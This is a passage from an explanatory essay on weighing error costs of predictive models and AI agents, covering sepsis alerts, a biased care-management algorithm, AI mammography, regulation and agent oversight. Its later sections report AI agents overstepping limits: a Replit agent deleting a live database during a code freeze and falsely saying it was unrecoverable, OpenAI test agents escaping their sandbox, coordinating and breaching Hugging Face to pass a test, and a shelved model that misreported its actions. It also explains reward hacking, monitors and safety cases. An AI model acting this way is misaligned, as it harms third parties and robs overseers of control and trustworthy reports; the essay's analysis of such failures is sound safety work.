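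Most of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic's developers identified cases from hospital bills. They dated each case to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned partly to predict what doctors were about to do anyway. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores generated after a doctor had acted.

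Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the Michigan stays. At the alert threshold the team studied, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, and flagged 6,971 patients. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so a doctor would have to examine about eight of them to find one case.

That ratio isn't necessarily bad. In the invented hospital, where a needless alarm costs $200 and a missed deterioration costs $9,800, an alarm is worth raising at any probability above 2%. But an alert helps only if the doctors have not already noticed the problem. Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one in 38 alerts. At the invented prices, those 183 alerts could save up to $1.79 million, while the other 6,788 would cost $1.36 million. The alerts would break even only if doctors acted successfully on about three quarters of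 the useful ones, and doctors who see 37 unhelpful alerts for each useful one may well ignore it.

The errors stayed hidden for so long because a missed case of sepsis looks like ordinary illness in a hospital where many patients are already very sick, and nobody records the mistake. The Michigan results appeared three years after Epic released the model, and to produce them researchers had to determine independently which patients had sepsis.

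Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The original was a form of logistic regression, while the new one combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

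To catch that 60%, one hospital system had to set the threshold at 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many more patients than it expected. The comparison also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the new model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all cases, so catching 60% of the others means catching about 42% of the total.

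Researchers also disagree about whether to count patients or predictions when evaluating a sepsis model. The usual method takes each patient's highest score, as though the model made one prediction per stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.86 by this method in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from three hospitals around Boston. When they checked the predictions hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The usual method makes the model look better partly because patients without sepsis go home sooner and so have fewer chances to trigger a false alert.

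The hourly result was better in the four-system comparison, at 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours, perhaps because those hospitals had tuned the model and the Boston hospitals had not. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a while to reduce the burden. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing them for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than guessing, because an early false alert could suppress a later true one.

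None of these studies measured whether the alerts saved lives. In 2022, Tarabichi and colleagues published a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department. Patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner when the system displayed a sepsis warning and notified a pharmacist than when staff saw no warning. The trial can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the pharmacist, but having someone whose job is to respond may matter as much as the AUC. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using Epic's new model, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

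### When spending stands in for need

A model can also predict its target accurately and still lead to the wrong decisions. American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs. Many chose these patients using a commercial algorithm that predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the algorithm in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

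Predicted cost can understate a patient's need. Sick people use more care, but Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one spends $7,000 a year and the other, who has no car and misses appointments, spends $5,000. A model that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the first patient ahead of the second. More training data or a better optimiser would only reinforce this ranking.

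The hospital automatically considered patients in the top 3% of risk scores for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if equally sick patients had the same chance of selection, the share of selected patients who were Black would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A sick person who misses extra care may end up in hospital months later, and nobody would trace this back to a risk score. The developer's checks could not have found the error either, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers found it only because they had separate measurements of health, such as blood pressure and diabetes control.

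After the researchers contacted the developer, they worked together on a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted health. On a national dataset, this reduced the excess untreated need among Black patients by 84%, measured by chronic conditions at the same risk score. The problem was much easier to fix than Zillow's or Epic's because the fault was in what the developers had trained the model to predict.

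### Breast screening in Sweden

In many European countries, two radiologists examine each screening mammogram. A missed cancer can be fatal, and a false alarm leads to further tests and weeks of worry. Radiologists are scarce, so a model that could safely replace some of the second readings would be valuable. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) began testing such a model in southwest Sweden in 2021.

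In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a trial in which a radiographer took each woman's images in the usual way and a computer then randomly assigned them to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a neural network scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first looked at the images without the marks.

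*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, which cover almost 106,000 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years. The detection rates in the first row of the table come from an earlier analysis of the same women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

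| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, though some accounts overstate the result. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents it as a 12% reduction, but the counts were 82 with AI and 93 without, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the reduced workload, and the trial narrowly met that standard.

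The extra detections are also hard to interpret. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so it had 65 more cancers in total. Since women were assigned to the groups at random and the groups were almost the same size, they should have had about the same number of cancers. Some of the extra ones were probably early cancers that would otherwise have appeared after the two years. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

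Even with these doubts, the trial is much better evidence than Epic's customers had when they switched on their alerts. It used the real alternative, two radiologists, as the comparison instead of a score on stored data. Doctors confirmed cancers by examining tissue, and researchers could find later cases through a national registry system. The AI therefore did not influence who counted as having cancer in the way that doctors' orders had influenced Epic's labels. Radiologists had also committed to a safety check after 80,000 women had joined, with a minimum of 3 detected cancers per 1,000. This minimum was rather low, since standard reading found 5.1 per 1,000 and detection could have fallen by 40% without failing the check.

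The design limited the harm from a bad model more effectively than that check did. The AI's scores determined which images got a second reading, but at least one radiologist read every image, so the AI could not clear a patient by itself. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. If the software had failed completely and given random scores, most women would have had one expert reading instead of two. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, so the loss would have been at most about that much, as long as the scores didn't mislead the radiologists.

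The proviso about misleading the radiologists matters because Sánchez describes smaller studies in which readers became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In a colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so something else may have caused the decline. But if doctors do lose skill by relying on AI, a reversible deployment could become hard to reverse.

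The trial used one AI system and one brand of scanner, with fairly experienced radiologists. Studies with different procedures have had similar results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Swedish trial in which one radiologist with AI detected at least as many cancers as two radiologists, and a Korean study in which a single reader found 13.8% more cancers with AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants them to keep monitoring it because its performance may vary between regions and over time.

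### The case against predicting people's futures

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that predictive optimisation should have to overcome a presumption against its use. They define it as using machine learning to predict future outcomes about individuals and making decisions about them on that basis. Examples include predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, a student will drop out or a parent will mistreat a child. The definition excludes MASAI, whose AI looks for cancers that are already there, and Zillow's model, which judged houses rather than people. It clearly includes the care-management algorithm.

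The first objection to basing decisions on predictions is that even a good prediction doesn't determine what to do. A court may correctly predict that a defendant will miss a hearing, and detain them, when a text message would have been enough to get them there. In an experiment in New York City, text reminders reduced missed court dates by about a fifth. Past decisions also distort the data. When researchers in the 1990s trained models to predict deaths from pneumonia, the models predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

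Several other objections match failures in the cases above. The measured target may differ from what the decision-maker cares about, as when spending is used to measure need, and the population may change after training. Errors may fall more heavily on some groups. People who learn how a system scores them may change their behaviour to get a better score without changing what the score was supposed to measure. Someone who receives a bad score often has no practical way to challenge it.

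The remaining objection is that many social outcomes cannot be predicted well. In a 2017 competition organised by sociologists at Princeton, 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out in more than 4,000 families, using thousands of facts about each family. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple model with four variables. If that result is typical, even a large investment in machine learning may hardly reduce e, the error rate.

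Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight especially consequential systems and concluded that their objections applied to all of them. They also list 27 questions for developers and critics to ask about any new system. An early draft called predictive optimisation presumptively illegitimate. The journal version claims that it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise, which is easier to test. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), who include several of the same researchers, argue for evaluating such systems as changes in policy, by their effect on people, instead of as predictions.

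A presumption makes most sense where a decision prevents anyone from finding out whether it was wrong. If a judge detains someone whom a model rates as dangerous, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime. A bank never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Whoever uses the model can count one kind of mistake but not the other, so they can't calculate a break-even rate without experimenting on people. The argument is weaker where, as in Sweden, someone can randomise the procedure and follow everyone afterwards. Nobody has run such a trial on most of the eight systems.

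### People and simple rules also make mistakes

Judges, doctors and loan officers also make predictions, so the basic comparison is between their errors and the model's. Sánchez cites estimates that American doctors make diagnostic errors affecting about 5% of adult outpatients, or 12 million people, each year, and that diagnostic errors leave about 795,000 people dead or permanently disabled. When human error is this common, rejecting a moderately good model could lead to many deaths.

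In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated that if a model replaced New York City judges in deciding whom to detain before trial, it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or detain up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The researchers could not observe what detained people would have done if released, so they relied on some judges releasing many more defendants than others.

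These figures come from a simulation, though, and real judges don't have to follow a model. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the requirement increased releases only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. As critics of predictive optimisation argue, a model's effect on a decision depends on the people who use it.

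The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin accepts that models can be useful but objects to ones that people cannot understand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an understandable model need not be less accurate, though many people assume it must be. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and criminal record, simple and complex models often perform about equally well.

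One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have used, which can take more than 100 pieces of information. On data from Florida, a short list of rules was about as accurate. It predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

A defendant can check these facts and point out a mistake. With COMPAS, a clerk's typing error could change the score without anyone noticing.

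Rudin also rejects the common compromise of keeping the complex model and adding a second program to explain its output. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If it matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and nobody can tell which. She proposes that developers not use a black box for certain important decisions when an interpretable model performs as well.

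Rudin's main supporting argument is that many problems have many different models with nearly the same accuracy, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is plausible for a table of facts about defendants but harder to believe for mammograms, where nobody has written a short list of rules that rivals a radiologist. However, her own research includes image models that provide similar examples to justify their answers.

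Epic's two sepsis models complicate the argument for simple models. The first was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of learned model, and it performed worse at every hospital in the comparison than the more complicated model that replaced it. But a model's simplicity helps only if someone with the right knowledge can inspect it, and this one was proprietary, so outsiders couldn't easily do so. If they could have, a doctor might have noticed immediately that it used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis.

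A simple rule can also share the faults of the system it replaces. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed that untrained volunteers predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, and so did a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions. All three were right roughly two thirds of the time. This supports Rudin, because a court loses no accuracy by choosing the readable formula, but about a third of the predictions will still be wrong. The lack of a better alternative is not enough reason to jail people on the basis of those predictions.

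### What regulators now require

The MASAI researchers tested a fixed version of their software, but developers often want to retrain their models as new data arrive. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects a company to submit a new application before making a significant change to a medical device. This protects patients from untested updates, but it can leave a hospital using a model that its developer knows how to improve.

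Since a change in the law in December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Its guidance asks the company to describe the changes it intends to make, such as retraining a mammography model for a new brand of scanner, and to assess their benefits and risks. The plan should also explain how the company will collect data, retrain and test each new version, including the results a version must achieve before release. The company can then release updates without a new application if they follow the plan. The plan doesn't cover an update that fails the tests or changes what the device is for.

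This is a sensible way to keep some of the speed of advertising's trial and error, but how well it works depends on how much the tests can detect. Suppose a mammography model finds 80% of cancers and an update reduces that to 75%. By the formula for A/B tests, a company would need about 1,000 cancers for each version to detect the drop reliably, more than the 775 in the whole of MASAI. It would need fewer if it ran both versions on the same stored images, but that wouldn't show how radiologists will respond to the new version.

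The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts systems by what people use them for. One list of high-risk uses includes decisions about education, hiring, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and justice. The list covers targeting job advertisements, but not ordinary advertising or video recommendations. A separate category covers AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law, including many medical devices. The Act also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality, which is close to what Wang and colleagues would want.

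Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check their training data, keep records, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it and resist trusting it too much. These requirements set no maximum error rate, and the list of high-risk systems is based on use, not on how often a system errs or how well the alternative performs. Such a list is crude, but officials can apply it before anyone has measured e or C. A rule based on expected cost would have cleared the care-management algorithm if its developer had supplied the numbers.

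These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were late. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their developers later significantly change the design. A developer may therefore find it cheaper to leave an old model alone than to improve it.

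## Does the old reasoning hold for AI agents and for their training?

The AI Act sorts systems by their use, which suits a model that does one job. But an AI agent may rename some files, pay an invoice and email a customer within a few minutes. Renaming the wrong file does about as little harm as choosing the wrong advertisement. Paying the wrong supplier can cost thousands of dollars, and the email can't be unsent.

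### From answers to actions

A chatbot only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. A wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it, so its expected cost is

e × a × H,

where e is the probability of a wrong answer, a is the share of wrong answers that people act on, and H is the harm when they do. Suppose a chatbot sometimes suggests a command that would delete the wrong folder, and users spot nine out of ten of these mistakes before running anything. Then a is 0.1. An agent runs the command itself, so a rises to 1 and the expected cost increases tenfold, although the model is exactly as accurate as before.

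The cost of an error also varies from one action to the next. The table gives invented figures for an agent that handles a small firm's email and accounts.

| Action | Benefit | Cost of an error | Break-even error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search the mailbox | $0.05 | $0.10 | 50% |
| Draft a reply | $0.50 | $1 | 50% |
| Send the reply | $0.10 | $50 | 0.2% |
| Pay an invoice | $1 | $2,000 | 0.05% |
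| Permanently delete old records | $0.10 | $10,000 | 0.001% |

An agent that gets 1% of each kind of action wrong is easily good enough to search and draft, but nowhere near good enough to send, pay or delete without a check. Approving or rejecting the whole product would either allow dangerous work or forbid useful work, so it makes more sense to assess each kind of action separately.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and gets 1% of them wrong. An error costs 10 cents on 992 of the actions and $500 on the other eight. The expected loss is about $1 a day from the 992 and $40 from the eight, so fewer than 1% of the actions account for about 98% of that loss.

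Human checks cost money too. If a person earning $30 an hour takes six seconds to review an action, each review costs 5 cents. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors. Reviewing all thousand actions a day costs $50 and prevents about $37 of harm, while reviewing only the eight expensive ones costs 40 cents and prevents $36. The real difference is probably larger, because someone who sees eight requests a day will read them more carefully than someone who sees a thousand.

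### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose tools build software from users' descriptions. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing without permission. By his account, it then ran a command that erased his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then wrote that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

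For most of the project, the agent's mistakes were broken pages or faulty functions that Lemkin could ask it to fix. But the agent also had access to the live database, and nothing in the software enforced the freeze, which existed only as Lemkin's text instruction to the model.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Separating the databases makes a wrong command much less harmful, because it destroys a practice copy instead of live data, though the agent is no less likely to run one.

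The same deletion can take a few minutes to fix or destroy a business, depending on whether there is a backup and whether the user knows about it. TinyFish, a company that sells AI agents, argues similarly in its newsletter that an action isn't reversible if the undo exists only in principle. Lemkin had a working undo, but might have lost the data if he had believed the agent. His story is one user's account, so we can't tell from it how often agents do this.

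### What agents do

There is better evidence on how often agents take actions that people can't reverse. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from customers who build their own software on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running code or sending a message. Anthropic's model Claude read each call in context and scored its risk from 1 (a mistake would have no consequences) to 10 (a mistake could do substantial harm). Claude also scored how independently the agent was acting. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

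The vast majority of calls were low-risk. Groups with higher risk scores included retrieving patients' medical records, at 4.4, and releasing bug fixes to live web applications, at 3.6. Claude judged that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. It judged only 0.8% of calls to be irreversible, such as those that sent an email to a customer. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test the work before using it.

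These figures support the view that most agent errors do little harm, but they don't show how many of the irreversible actions were mistakes or how much harm those mistakes did. Many irreversible actions are also trivial, such as sending an email with a typo. But at this rate, a provider that handled 100 million calls a day would process 800,000 irreversible actions in that time.

Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to rate its own traffic, and it reports several problems with the ratings. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, although they checked the ratings against internal data where they could. Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. Claude also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest groups were security tests.

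The 0.8% figure is particularly sensitive to labelling errors because the category is so small. If Claude wrongly labelled just 0.5% of the reversible calls as irreversible, those mistakes would make up more than half of the calls it counted as irreversible. If it missed half of the irreversible calls and made no other mistakes, the true share would be 1.6%. Its errors as a rater may also be correlated with its errors as an agent, since a model that fails to recognise a dangerous action while taking it may fail again when scoring it.

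Anthropic could only study these calls one at a time, and assessing actions separately can miss risks that come from combining them. Reading a confidential file and posting on a public website may each look harmless, but together they can leak the file. A good assessment therefore has to consider what the agent has already done and what it can access.

### When an agent should ask

Developers' published rules follow some of this reasoning. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document that describes how the model should behave, Claude should be especially cautious before potentially destructive actions, because that is usually when stopping for human confirmation is most worthwhile. The constitution also suggests making choices clear and reversible so that the agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, agents should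 avoid or minimise unintended side effects and tell users about them.

A model may not follow such instructions reliably, so products also enforce limits in ordinary software. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires the user to approve each action. TinyFish reports that GitLab's controls depend on whether a call reads, writes or deletes, and that GitHub's cloud agent can't merge its own changes into a project by default.

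Cursor, which makes a programming tool with built-in agents, tries to interrupt people less. Many commands need no review because they are on a list of permitted commands or run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can affect. A separate model allows or blocks the rest. Cursor's engineers test the same case repeatedly, and if the model allows it six times and blocks it four, they usually conclude that the model's instructions are too vague.

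Many users stop approving every step. In Anthropic's study, new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. It argues that laws should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

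The invented example of 1,000 actions supports this argument, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer approvals. Also, a user can only interrupt an action that takes a while. A programmer can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a program, but a deletion or a payment may finish in a second, so it needs a check beforehand.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, which is a form of abstention. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the model can partly detect its own uncertainty, but the study doesn't show that it stops at the right moments.

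### Learning by acting

Confirmation steps protect people from a finished product's errors. In reinforcement learning, the system learns by acting, so an error can affect the outside world before the product is finished.

The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score serves as a loss function, and it can differ just as much from the real cost of errors. If a grader checks only whether the answer is right, a model that steals the answer gets full marks, which developers call reward hacking.

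Suppose 1% of a model's attempts use a forbidden shortcut that works half the time, while honest attempts succeed 10% of the time. If each round of training teaches the model to imitate only its successful attempts, the odds of a shortcut rise fivefold per round. Shortcuts go from 1% of attempts to about 5%, then 20%, then 56%. Real training usually moves in smaller steps, but in the same direction. If a monitor catches 80% of successful shortcuts and the grader marks those as failures, shortcuts succeed only 10% of the time and training no longer favours them.

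Agents need tools to practise with, so developers train and test them in sandboxes. A sandbox limits the harm from errors while the developer learns from them, much as a staged rollout does by starting with a small share of traffic. If an agent escapes the sandbox, its errors can do as much harm as those of a released product.

### The Hugging Face incident

This happened at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls isolating them from the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200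 agents had joined the attack.

The agents were trying to pass their test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had the expected answer by cheating, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

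Training seems to have made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that attempts to probe off-limits parts of the system had become more common and that training had reinforced them. The company says this may have contributed to the model's behaviour in the tests, which is plausible but unproven.

OpenAI also had protections that it wasn't using. When it later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, it found that these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident.

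OpenAI also missed earlier chances to stop the agents. An internal team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the breach. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the managers handling it didn't realise how significant that communication was. OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

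OpenAI's internal test harmed another company, Hugging Face, which had no say in the decision to run it. Mistakes in the test had seemed likely to do little harm because no customer was using the model, and OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

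OpenAI's earlier safety rules focused more on release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave priority to capabilities that could cause severe harm that was "instantaneous or irremediable", among other criteria. It required safeguards for models with "Critical" capability both during development and before deployment. Models with "High" capability needed them only before deployment, so the requirement gave no protection from a model at that level that was never released.

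### Pauses and a shelved model

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that its largest planned run was still on hold. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the monitored work. For work that uses $100 million of computing, monitoring would cost another $20 million and would break even by removing a 2% chance of a $1 billion loss.

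A second pause followed in September. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate model that it had planned to release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe. Rules about confirmation should prevent these faults, but they were worse in the newer model. Because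 OpenAI found them before release, it lost a product launch and some computing, and it still hopes to build later models from the same base.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. At the end of August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also delayed pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, by six weeks. It made that decision independently of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

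### Safety cases before training

During its second pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a structured safety argument before continuing a training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applied this idea to every reinforcement learning run for frontier (the most advanced) models.

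Under the proposed safety case, developers should repair faulty tasks and penalise reward hacking, so that training doesn't reinforce it. They should contain the agents in sandboxes and keep testing whether agents can get out. They should also monitor the run, which should pause automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes two further precautions. Developers should store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter, and they should prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders could see it, training could reward reasoning that looks innocent, and the monitors that read it would become less useful.

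The review is stricter than an ordinary sign-off. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone else on the team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the people running the training have to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for a run are also accountable for its safety in their performance reviews.

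A safety case is useful here because nobody can do a million training runs to find out whether one in a million ends in disaster, so the developer has to argue from how the protections work. As with two versions of the same flight software, a second protection adds little if it tends to fail when the first does. An agent skilled enough to escape from a sandbox may also be skilled enough to hide from the monitors. The safety case therefore needs evidence about how the two failures are related, which is probably the hardest part to supply.

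OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

The company has since put parts of the proposal into practice. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job involving agents must now have an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room can stop a job within 35 seconds of receiving the instruction, and if Control Room fails, the models produce nothing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release.

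Stopping a job takes 35 seconds, but somebody has to decide to do it first. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the job. An agent could therefore keep going for about an hour after detection. That would be an improvement on the six weeks before the Hugging Face breach and could stop a long series of intrusions, but it would be too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database in one second.

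Outsiders also have some access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, which will examine alignment and monitoring in its largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz welcomes this in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Under the terms for one assessor, Apollo Research, OpenAI may ask it to leave confidential information out of a report, but not to omit a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

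Independent assessment matters because OpenAI otherwise writes, reviews and approves its own safety cases. In the same month, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. No court has yet tested these allegations.

Caution also puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models crossed each capability threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for shared rules.

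The thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't measure which tools a model has, and for an agent these largely determine the cost of an error.

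### The case for letting agents make mistakes

Trial and error is still a reasonable way to develop most agents. If Anthropic's figures are roughly right, more than 98% of agents' actions can be undone. Requiring a safety case before an agent renames a file would waste far more than it saved. Even in the hypothetical accounts example, the agent could search and draft without supervision.

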